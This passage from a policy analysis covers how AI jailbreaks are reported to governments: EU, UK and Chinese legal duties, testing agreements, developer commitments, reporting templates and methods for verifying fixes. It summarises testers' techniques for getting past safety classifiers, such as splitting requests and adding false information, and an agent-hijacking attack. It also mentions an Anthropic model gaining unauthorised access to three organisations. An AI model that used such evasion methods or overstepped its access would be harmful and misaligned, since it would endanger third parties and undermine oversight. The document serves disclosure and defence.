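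The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, links the requests to OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

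*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One possible objection to coverage is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. A developer could make the same argument about a jailbreak of an unreleased model, but it would be much weaker for a model already on sale.

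For unused jailbreaks, the AI Office's power to request information may matter more than a developer's duty to report incidents. The Office can ask a developer which universal jailbreaks it knows about and fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer, but this depends on officials knowing enough to ask.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers jailbreaks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers file through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the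 reports go to both ENISA and a national incident response team.

A jailbreak found by a company's own testers does not trigger this duty. The legal definition, quoted by ComplexDiscovery, requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. If criminals are using the jailbreak, the developer has to consider whether the model is part of a covered product and whether the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

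The Act applies to products, including the remote computing they need to work. It could therefore cover a phone or desktop app that depends on a model running on the developer's servers. It probably does not cover a model that people can use only through a website.

A jailbreak could count as a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act because the Act defines the term broadly, as any weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines cyber threats to include potential harm to people other than the system's users, so a jailbreak that helps someone attack a power company could fit. Recital 115 of the AI Act also lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the issues that a model's cybersecurity protection should address. The recital does not determine what the Cyber Resilience Act means, but it suggests that EU legislators did not see safeguards as entirely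 separate from cybersecurity.

The argument against is that the user in a typical jailbreak has permission to use the model and gets it to give an answer it should refuse, without breaking into anything. Companies often make this distinction. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google divides prompt attacks into four categories but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. The reporting timetable also suits software bugs better than jailbreaks. If every successful jailbreak by a malicious user counted, developers might have to send warnings constantly, and they could struggle to say when a fix was available because variants often keep working.

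The phrase about the owner's permission could support either side. A developer owns the servers that run its model and forbids jailbreaking in its terms of use, so a malicious user arguably exploits that system without permission. But if the phrase refers only to a system the attacker has broken into, an ordinary jailbreak does not qualify.

The Act most clearly covers attacks that hijack an AI agent and take control of the computers it is using, like the one CAISI demonstrated against ChatGPT Agent in 2025. If criminals used such an attack against a covered product, the developer should report it. A jailbreak that only gets a model to give forbidden answers is probably outside the Act, although no court or regulator is known to have settled the question.

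The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint or media report can also start the reporting period, so a developer cannot wait for its own engineers to discover the problem. The Act's maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the provision on fines is not among those that took effect early, so the fines apparently do not apply until December 11, 2027.

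### The United Kingdom

No British law specifically requires AI developers to report jailbreaks or AI incidents to the government. UK AISI has no regulation to enforce, as the EU Code's drafters pointed out in 2025, so it depends on developers' cooperation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI access to non-public versions of their classifiers. Both companies did so voluntarily, and another developer could refuse.

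In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Developers should check whether Parliament has acted since then before assuming that cooperation is still voluntary.

As introduced in November 2025, the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services, data centres and some IT providers to report significant cyber incidents within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72 hours. If an attacker used a jailbroken model against a hospital, the duty would apply to the incident at the hospital. The model's developer would not have to report the jailbreak merely because it had built the model.

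General data protection law can still require a report. If a jailbreak exposes personal data through a security breach, the company responsible for the data normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions involves no such breach.

### China's 48-hour rule

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on September 1, 2021. Companies that provide "network products" in China, which include software and hardware, must report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the rule applies even if no attacker has exploited the flaw. The regulations encourage outside researchers to report vulnerabilities but don't require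 them to.

The regulations do not mention AI models or jailbreaks. An ordinary bug in the software that runs a model fits easily within them. The arguments over whether a jailbreak fits are much the same as in the EU, but the consequences are greater. If Chinese authorities treated jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba would have to report each one within 48 hours of discovery. The rule would matter less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models in China.

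The regulations also forbid giving undisclosed vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. If jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities, a researcher in China could report one in Claude to Anthropic but not to CAISI or UK AISI.

A jailbreak is more likely to require a report under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public and discovers illegal content must stop the content, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. It must also report users it catches using the service for illegal activities. A jailbreak that produces banned political material could therefore be reportable even if it endangers no one. The measures do not set a deadline in hours or make clear whether they cover content that a company's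 own testers produce.

China's cybersecurity incident rules, which took effect on November 1, 2025, set short deadlines but apply only to incidents that harm networks, data or services. Most network operators have four hours to report an incident that reaches the "relatively major" level, and critical infrastructure operators have one hour. A jailbreak found in testing would not have to be reported under these rules, but an attack that used one might.

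### Evidence that China's reports helped its hackers

Security researchers outside China have long suspected that its government uses reported vulnerabilities for espionage. The security company Recorded Future found that a national vulnerability database linked to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, was slow to publish some of the most dangerous flaws. Its later report, *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* (2018), showed that the database's operators had hidden the delays by changing at least 267 publication dates. This is strong evidence of concealment, but it predates the 48-hour rule.

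*Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how vulnerability reports could pass under the newer system from the industry ministry to other bodies, including the MSS. The *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2022* had already found that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed. Microsoft considered the new reporting rule a likely reason.

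There is stronger evidence that an intelligence agency has access to the reports than that Chinese hackers have used them. Cary and Del Rosso documented a route from the reports to the agency, whereas Microsoft inferred a connection largely from timing. The hackers may also have found more zero-days themselves or bought them. Neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso traced a specific attack to a report that a company had to file under the 2021 rule.

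China has also punished a company for not promptly reporting a vulnerability to the government. In November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported the Log4Shell vulnerability to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software. Because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well, the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. This gives companies a reason to report even when they doubt that the rule applies.

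Reports of jailbreaks in Chinese models might be less useful to Chinese intelligence than zero-days, because the state could ask the developer for a version without safeguards. A report about a foreign model could be more valuable, since it might give hackers access to capabilities that no Chinese model has.

### The duties compared

The table lists the main duties that a jailbreak could trigger. The duties in the first EU row and the row on China's incident rules apply only if actual harm has occurred.

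| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident report | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report update | Finding that materially undermines the case for acceptable risk | Reasonable time, then 5 business days after approval | AI Office | No separate fine, but possible action under the AI Act |
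| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability, if a jailbreak counts | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | ENISA and a national response team | 2.5% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, apparently from December 2027 |
| UK data protection law | Personal data breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection regulator | 2% of turnover or £8.7 million, whichever is higher |
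| China, 2021 vulnerability rule | Any vulnerability in a network product, if a jailbreak counts | 48 hours | Industry ministry | 500,000 yuan under the law as it stood in 2021 |
| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content or illegal use | None in hours | Relevant authorities | Depends on the law broken; can include suspension of the service |
| China, 2025 incident rules | "Relatively major" cybersecurity incident | 4 hours for most operators | Provincial internet regulator | Depends on the law broken |

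## Sharing a jailbreak voluntarily: agreements, recipients and what a report contains

Most sharing of jailbreaks with governments is voluntary, because the law rarely covers a jailbreak that nobody has used. Much of it happens under agreements that let government testers examine a developer's models. Anthropic has also publicly promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, but it set no deadline. No federal office is known to have a process specifically for receiving jailbreak reports, so anyone with a finding outside those agreements has to choose a recipient and arrange confidentiality case by case.

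### Testing agreements with governments

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. Meta is not among the five companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before release and research on AI security. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that CAISI has renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

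Under the terms reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI can continue to assess a model after its release, when most outside researchers first get access to it and can test it for jailbreaks. Developers may also give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers can compare a jailbroken model with an unprotected one to measure how much of the model's ability the jailbreak unlocks.

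No publicly described term requires a developer to pass on jailbreaks that its own staff, customers or bounty hunters find. Unless the agreements contain stricter unpublished terms, a developer could cooperate fully with CAISI's tests and never mention a jailbreak that a customer reported.

### What government testers found in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with CAISI and UK AISI on September 12, 2025. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two institutes tested several versions of its classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers got past early versions by disguising harmful requests, splitting them into innocent-looking parts and adding false information that misled the classifiers. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak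 into an effective universal one.

Anthropic blocked some of these attacks individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards. Anthropic does not say in its account which institute found what or how long each fix took, so outsiders cannot use the account to judge how quickly the company acts on a report.

OpenAI said its staff met UK AISI's testers roughly once a week. Some of the institute's reports led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers. CAISI at first thought the two flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers. It realised they were dangerous only when it combined them with another attack. A finder should therefore not withhold a weakness just because it looks harmless by itself.

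Both accounts come from companies with an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success, but both also disclose serious failures. In both, technical teams that already knew each other's systems exchanged reports directly. Anthropic let the testers see its classifiers' scores as they worked, gave them a list of known vulnerabilities and kept in daily contact during critical periods. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 did not go through a channel like this.

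### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks or the safeguards of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), but two of its provisions could affect how developers share jailbreaks.

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms they are real, and helps prioritise repairs and distribute patches. This process suits a flaw in a bank's software much better than a weakness in a model's refusals.

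Section 3(b) required officials to design a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", and that release may come well before the public one. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The section does not mention CAISI, but officials must consult the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

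Under Section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The framework must include confidentiality and non-disclosure terms, but these concern access to models and would not automatically cover a jailbreak report sent months later. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer that wants enforceable confidentiality therefore needs a separate agreement or a statute that protects the information.

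A jailbreak can still produce something that belongs in the clearinghouse. If a jailbroken model finds an unknown flaw in hospital software, for example, the tester should report the flaw to the software's maker or the clearinghouse, and the jailbreak to the model's developer and perhaps CAISI. Separate reports keep the jailbreak away from people who only need to repair the software.

The government launched the clearinghouse in July. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, describes it as a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share vulnerabilities and avoid duplicating work. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the group included developers of open-source models but did not name them. Axios had expected in June that the clearinghouse would also handle jailbreaks, but nothing in the description of the launch suggests that it does.

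In early August, leading AI companies agreed to the early-access framework at a White House meeting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration does not plan to publish it. Her sources said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define those terms. It appears not to cover open-weight models.

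Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the review more useful for finding jailbreaks, because an early version may not have its final safeguards. None of the reported terms covers jailbreaks found after release. Only the participating companies have seen the framework, so an independent researcher cannot check whether it names a contact for reports.

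### What developers have promised

Anthropic made the clearest public commitment on June 30, when the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic promised to:

- investigate "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns" quickly and notify "appropriate government counterparts"
- share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them
- give the government its threat intelligence reports before publishing them
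- take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities
- give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards

The company also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

The promise to notify leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. It does not define "significant", name an agency or set a deadline, and the company investigates before it notifies anyone. Anthropic could make the promise more precise by tying it to its own severity scale. For example, it could commit to notifying CAISI within 24 hours of provisionally rating a jailbreak CJS-3 or higher. If it put that rule in its published safety framework, California could enforce it under SB 53.

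Other developers' frameworks are generally vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on dozens of criteria, including how firmly they commit to sharing information with governments and other developers. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, an Emirati AI company, scored 90%, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less.

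Some of the wording commits companies to very little. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the authorities if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses a material risk to public safety. OpenAI mentions working with governments but does not specify what it would share. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August its framework read "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues cite no commitment from Meta in their discussion of information sharing.

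A company can score highly without promising to report jailbreaks. Anthropic earned much of its score by committing to tell the US government when a model needs stronger protections than its basic standard. Whether a model needs them depends on what it can do, so a jailbreak could later defeat those protections without triggering another notice.

A company with a low score may still share a good deal in practice. OpenAI scored 10% even though it had worked through more than a dozen vulnerability reports with UK AISI. Stelling and colleagues assessed published promises, which companies can revise at any time. The scores are most useful for predicting what a company would have to do if cooperation became inconvenient, which for most of the 12 companies is very little.

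### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not appear to cover reporting jailbreaks to the government. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, in which internal teams and outside auditors report to an independent committee of each company's board.

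A company that follows the Accord should monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so its board might well learn of a serious jailbreak. Neither Mascellino nor Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a duty to report it to an agency. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and could use those meetings to agree on when to report a jailbreak.

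Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, though both are likely to have findings worth sharing. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, and Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak.

### Sharing between developers

Developers can also warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Amazon's safety framework describes using the Forum to share signs of threats and responses to them. Sharing could help when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because each company can test its own model and compare fixes.

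How much the members use the agreement is unknown, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish this. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors. A company may hesitate to tell rivals about its weaknesses, and a developer outside the Forum could miss the warning. A finder who tells one member cannot be sure that the other members or the government will hear about the jailbreak.

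### Choosing a recipient

The developer should normally hear first because it can change the safeguards, suspend accounts and check its records for other users of the same technique. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and the relevant records may be gone if a report arrives later than that.

Some findings need other recipients as well:

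- If a jailbreak could substantially help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a weapon, the finder should tell CAISI or UK AISI at the same time as the developer.
- If it works on several companies' models, each developer needs a report. CERT/CC can help coordinate them.
- If someone appears about to use it to hurt people, the finder should call the police or another emergency authority before preparing a technical report.
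- If it produces sexual images of children, the finder should not copy or send them, because possessing them can be a crime even as evidence. Specialist child-protection hotlines can explain how to report the problem lawfully.

CAISI is the most natural US recipient for a technical report because it tests safeguards and already works with five major developers. The NSA has more experience with classified information, but an independent researcher may have no practical way to work with the agency. A finder who instead contacts a senior official, as Amazon's chief executive did, may get a faster response, but the official may not be able to judge the evidence.

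Reaching the right team at a developer can also be difficult. Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, and explicitly allows researchers to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google relies on tools inside its products, such as a "thumbs-down" button and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither tool lets the finder explain how a jailbreak works, and neither guarantees a response. Someone who finds a severe jailbreak in a Google model may need a personal contact, or CERT/CC as an intermediary.

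Researchers should check their legal position before they test or report anything. Looking for harmful outputs can breach a developer's terms of use, and a non-disclosure agreement from a bounty programme may restrict whom they can tell. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. Researchers can avoid the most obvious legal risk by testing exploits on their own computers.

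### What to send first and what to hold back

The first notice should let the recipient judge how urgent the problem is without showing anyone how to repeat the jailbreak. Ordinary email is a poor way to send a working jailbreak because people forward messages, and copies stay in inboxes for years. The finder can first describe the affected model, the type of harm and the strength of the evidence, then send the prompts and outputs once the recipient has set up an encrypted channel and named the people who will have access.

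Longpre and colleagues found that most of the forms they surveyed do not collect details that developers need. A report that names only "Claude" or "ChatGPT" is not specific enough, because the same company offers several models and versions through websites, programming interfaces and other firms' products, and their safeguards may differ. The recipient also needs to know whether the finder has published the jailbreak or is about to, since publication could make a repair urgent when it could otherwise wait a week. Only two of the 12 reporting systems, those of CERT/CC and Google, collected information about publication.

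FAR.AI separated the sensitive material in a similar way for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It gave developers an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The public version omits details that might help an attacker. Government bodies, developers and established researchers can request the full version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

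### Keeping the report confidential

Sending a report to a US agency creates a federal record that someone may request under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act has no exemption specifically for jailbreaks. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government, which should cover a developer's description of its own classifiers. It is less likely to cover a university researcher's finding about another organisation's model, because the finding may not be commercial. Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, but only the government can classify it. California's exemption for incident reports does not bind federal agencies.

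The finder should mark the sensitive parts of the report as confidential and ask the agency to give notice before releasing them. Agencies normally give such notice for confidential commercial information so that the company that supplied it can object. The finder can also demonstrate the jailbreak to officials live instead of handing over the full prompts, which leaves the agency with fewer records to release or lose in a breach.

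The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers stronger protection to companies that share "cyber threat indicators" by exempting the indicators from public-records laws and giving the companies some protection from lawsuits. The Act lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it temporarily that November. A company planning to rely on it should confirm that it is in force on the day of sharing.

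Even when the Act is in force, it may not cover every jailbreak. An indicator can describe a way to defeat a security control, which the Act defines as a control that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. A safety classifier that stops a model from attacking other people's computers arguably fits that definition, but one that blocks instructions for making a pathogen probably does not, because it protects people rather than information systems.

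To get the Act's protection from lawsuits, a company generally has to send the information through the Department of Homeland Security's system, so an email to CAISI may not qualify. The company must also remove personal information not directly related to the threat, which could mean editing users' conversations.

UK AISI is part of a government department that must answer freedom-of-information requests. Exemptions cover information given in confidence and information the government must withhold for national security. A researcher should agree in writing with UK AISI that the report is confidential before sending the details.

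### A model report

The following report and timetable are illustrative and do not come from any law or agency. In this invented case, a security company finds a jailbreak in a model called Example-5 and has no sign that attackers are using the jailbreak.

| Field | First notice | Details for the secure channel |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Name, organisation, telephone number and any financial interest in the developer or its rivals | Names of everyone who knows the method |
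| Model | Example-5, its version number, and access through the programming interface from the United States | Account details, settings and request times |
| Result | The same technique worked on 14 of 20 prohibited cyber requests | All prompts and outputs, including failed attempts |
| Capability gain | The model wrote a working exploit that two other public models failed to write | The exploit, the test environment and the dates of the comparison |
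| Severity | CJS-2 to CJS-4 on the July 2026 draft; tests on more software would narrow the range | The score and evidence for each axis |
| Misuse | No known use by attackers, based on a search of public forums | Accounts or messages that might show misuse |
| Publication | Nothing published, and no publication planned before the parties discuss timing | A draft of any planned article |
| Recipients | The developer and CAISI, both at the same time | Names of the people who may open the files |
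| Request | Acknowledge within 24 hours and provide an encrypted channel | Written terms for storing and sharing the files |

Giving the result as "14 of 20" is better than calling the jailbreak universal, because readers may use different thresholds for that term. The severity range shows what the finder does not yet know, and disclosing the financial interest helps officials judge whether a competitor may be exaggerating.

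The timetable starts when the finder has repeated the result once and is confident that it was not a fluke.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Hours 0 to 4 | The finder saves the evidence on an encrypted device and stops generating harmful material that the report does not need |
| By hour 24 | The finder sends the same first notice to the developer and CAISI |
| By hour 48 | Both recipients acknowledge it, and the finder sends the details through a secure channel |
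| By hour 72 | The developer reproduces the jailbreak or explains what is missing, and decides whether to restrict the model temporarily |
| Day 7 | The developer and CAISI each give a provisional severity grade, with written reasons |
| Day 14 | The developer reports on its fix and on any misuse found in its records |
| Day 30 | The parties review any unfinished work and warn other affected developers they have not yet told |
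| Day 90 | The parties decide whether the embargo should end |

If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the finder should call both recipients immediately and send the written notice afterwards. If the jailbreak gives attackers little or nothing new, the finder can leave CAISI out and give the developer more time.

For a possibly severe jailbreak, sending the same document to the government and the developer at the same time is a better compromise than notifying either one first. If the government hears first, the developer may have only hours to respond, as Anthropic says happened in June, while a developer that hears first can delay or play down the report. Officials notified at the same time may still act before anyone has confirmed the finding, but a clear statement of what remains untested should make a hasty response less likely.

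### Proposals for a better channel

Researchers have proposed several systems that would spare finders from organising all this themselves. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for jailbreak reports. Officials would reproduce the attack and close variants, test it on models from different developers, assess its severity and share the results across the government. CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

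In the Fable 5 dispute, such a process could have given officials their own comparison with other models, so they would not have had to rely on Anthropic's. But CNAS does not set deadlines or explain how the government would protect a finder's information. The process would also authorise public disclosure, so some researchers might worry about losing control of their work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would put an independent organisation in charge. It would accept reports all year, verify submitters' identities, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time under an embargo. Participating developers would fund rewards for finders. The organisation would also publish statistics on how often each model was jailbroken, how severe the jailbreaks were and how long the fixes took.

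This proposal would help independent researchers most, since they would need to submit a report only once. But an organisation that depends on developers for funding could come under pressure to grade jailbreaks leniently, and developers could refuse to join. Identity checks would make it harder for criminals to exploit the system but could also deter researchers who want to stay anonymous. Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow anonymous reports.

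Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for reporting AI flaws. Its form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions relevant to the flaw. The finder can save the report without sending it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. By default, FLARE-AI does not keep reports on a central server, which reduces the risk that one break-in would expose many unfixed flaws.

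FLARE-AI saves people from filling in many different forms, but it does not check whether a jailbreak works or decide how severe it is. It also does not produce reports in the format a particular regulator requires, so developers cannot use it to meet their legal duties. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions on real flaws. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

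*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system that borrows from the rules governments adopted after the 2008 financial crisis to detect risks building up across many banks. In the American version, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would receive reports and CAISI would evaluate them. Specialist groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models would then respond with measures prepared in advance.

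The most useful part of Mehta's proposal for jailbreaks is a warning triggered when the same type of jailbreak works on models from two or more developers within a set period. A central body could then recognise an industry-wide weakness that each company might see only as an isolated failure. For the warning to be reliable, developers would have to describe jailbreaks consistently, which they do not do now.

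Mehta's system would initially cover only models that developers use internally, so it would not have applied to the public version of Fable 5. Mehta acknowledges that neither BIS nor CAISI has the authority to require reports, and proposes a voluntary pilot. BIS would be an awkward recipient because it administers export controls, which the government used against Anthropic. Developers might share less with an office that could use a report to restrict their products. Mehta recognises the wider danger of government abuse and proposes legal limits on how officials could use the information.

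| Proposal | Who receives reports | Who checks them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | CAISI and the NSA | The same agencies | No deadlines or confidentiality rules |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | An independent clearinghouse | The clearinghouse and outside specialists | Depends on developers' money and cooperation |
| FLARE-AI | Recipients the finder selects | Each recipient | Does not verify or grade findings |
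| Mehta | BIS | CAISI | Covers only internal models at first |

Parts of these proposals could work together. FLARE-AI could supply a common form, an independent clearinghouse could check reports and alert developers, and CAISI could receive the serious ones for the government. The clearinghouse would take time and money to build, but CAISI could start by publishing a contact address, an encrypted upload page and a short explanation of who will see a report. It could do this without the power to compel reports, and independent researchers would at least know where to send theirs.

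## Checking a report: is the jailbreak real, is it fixed, and was everything reported

A government that receives a jailbreak report has to check whether the jailbreak works, whether the developer's fix holds, and whether the developer has reported everything it knows. Skilled testers with access to the model can do the first two fairly well. The third is much harder, because officials cannot test a jailbreak that nobody has told them about.

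### Reproducing the jailbreak

Testers should start with the exact model version and settings that the finder used. A developer can change its classifiers without renaming the model, so if a jailbreak fails today, it may never have worked, or the developer may have fixed it since. Testers can only tell which is true if the developer has kept the old version, including its safeguards, and lets them run it.

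Testers should then repeat the attack, because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. When they report a success rate, they should also explain what they repeated. If a jailbreak works 70% of the time across 20 requests, it might always work on 14 of them and never on the other six, or it might work 70% of the time on each. An attacker who wants one particular answer gains from trying again in the second case, but may not in the first.

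A model that stops refusing can still give wrong answers, so someone has to check the output, and for weapons that means asking experts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked experts which parts of AI-generated attack plans it could safely check, then checked them using research, surveillance and interviews (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators consulted a bomb squad commander. Reviewers can find errors this way and judge whether a plan is plausible, but they can't show whether a novice could carry it out.

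Finally, testers should give the same task to other public models, because the capability-gain score depends on that comparison. Each model should get the same tools and number of attempts, and similar effort. If testers spend a week jailbreaking one model and ask the others only once, they will exaggerate what the jailbreak adds.

### A worked example

Suppose CAISI checks the sample report on Example-5, the invented model whose jailbreak produced an exploit that two other public models failed to write. Testers request the exploit ten times in each set-up, each time in a new conversation, and run every result on an isolated computer. With the jailbreak, Example-5 writes nine programs that look like exploits, but only seven work. The table compares these results with what testers might find in 100 trials if the success rates stayed the same.

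| Set-up | Working exploits in 10 trials | Plausible success rate | Working exploits in 100 trials | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example-5 with the jailbreak | 7 | 35% to 93% | 70 | 60% to 79% |
| Example-5 asked directly | 0 | 0% to 31% | 0 | 0% to 4% |
| Best other public model | 2 | 3% to 56% | 20 | 13% to 29% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from the exact binomial method. Ten trials are enough to show that the jailbreak makes a difference, since Example-5 never wrote the exploit when asked directly.

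Ten trials are too few to establish the capability gain. The ranges for Example-5 and the other public model overlap, and two equally capable models would produce a gap this large by chance about 7% of the time. The other model also succeeded twice, so the finder was wrong to suggest that only Example-5 could do the task. The finder may have tried the other models too few times.

With 100 trials, chance no longer credibly explains the gap. Running that many may be easy when a computer can check each exploit, but impractical when a specialist has to read each answer. Officials who can run only ten should report the range along with the rate. Repeating one exploit doesn't measure results on other tasks, so a broad claim needs tests on several.

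### Testing the fix

The simplest test of a fix is to run the original attack again. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, worked about half the time before OpenAI fixed the flaws. If it still worked that often, five attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time, so a few trials can show that a fix has had a large effect.

Ruling out occasional success takes many more trials. Twenty failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, and it takes about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 1%. Even 1% can matter, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Account bans should stop many attackers before they make that many attempts, so testers need to check that the bans work too.

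Testers should next try variants of the jailbreak, changing features such as the wording, language and task. They should give the developer some of the variants and keep the rest secret. If the new classifier blocks 98% of the shared variants but only 60% of the secret ones, the developer has mostly trained it to recognise the shared examples.

In 2025, OpenAI used a set of universal jailbreaks from UK AISI both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement. It does not say whether it reserved any of them for the measurement, so the results may have overstated how well the monitors would handle new attacks. UK AISI's repeated testing of the strengthened safeguards is better evidence, because its testers could adapt to each fix.

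A fix also blocks some harmless requests, and the average rate can hide a large effect on one group of users. Suppose a model receives a million harmless coding requests a day, and a new classifier raises the share it blocks from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 4,000 more requests. If 10,000 of the million come from people doing defensive security work, and all the extra blocks fall on them, the classifier blocks another 40% of their requests. Testers should therefore measure false alarms separately for the people whose work most resembles an attack.

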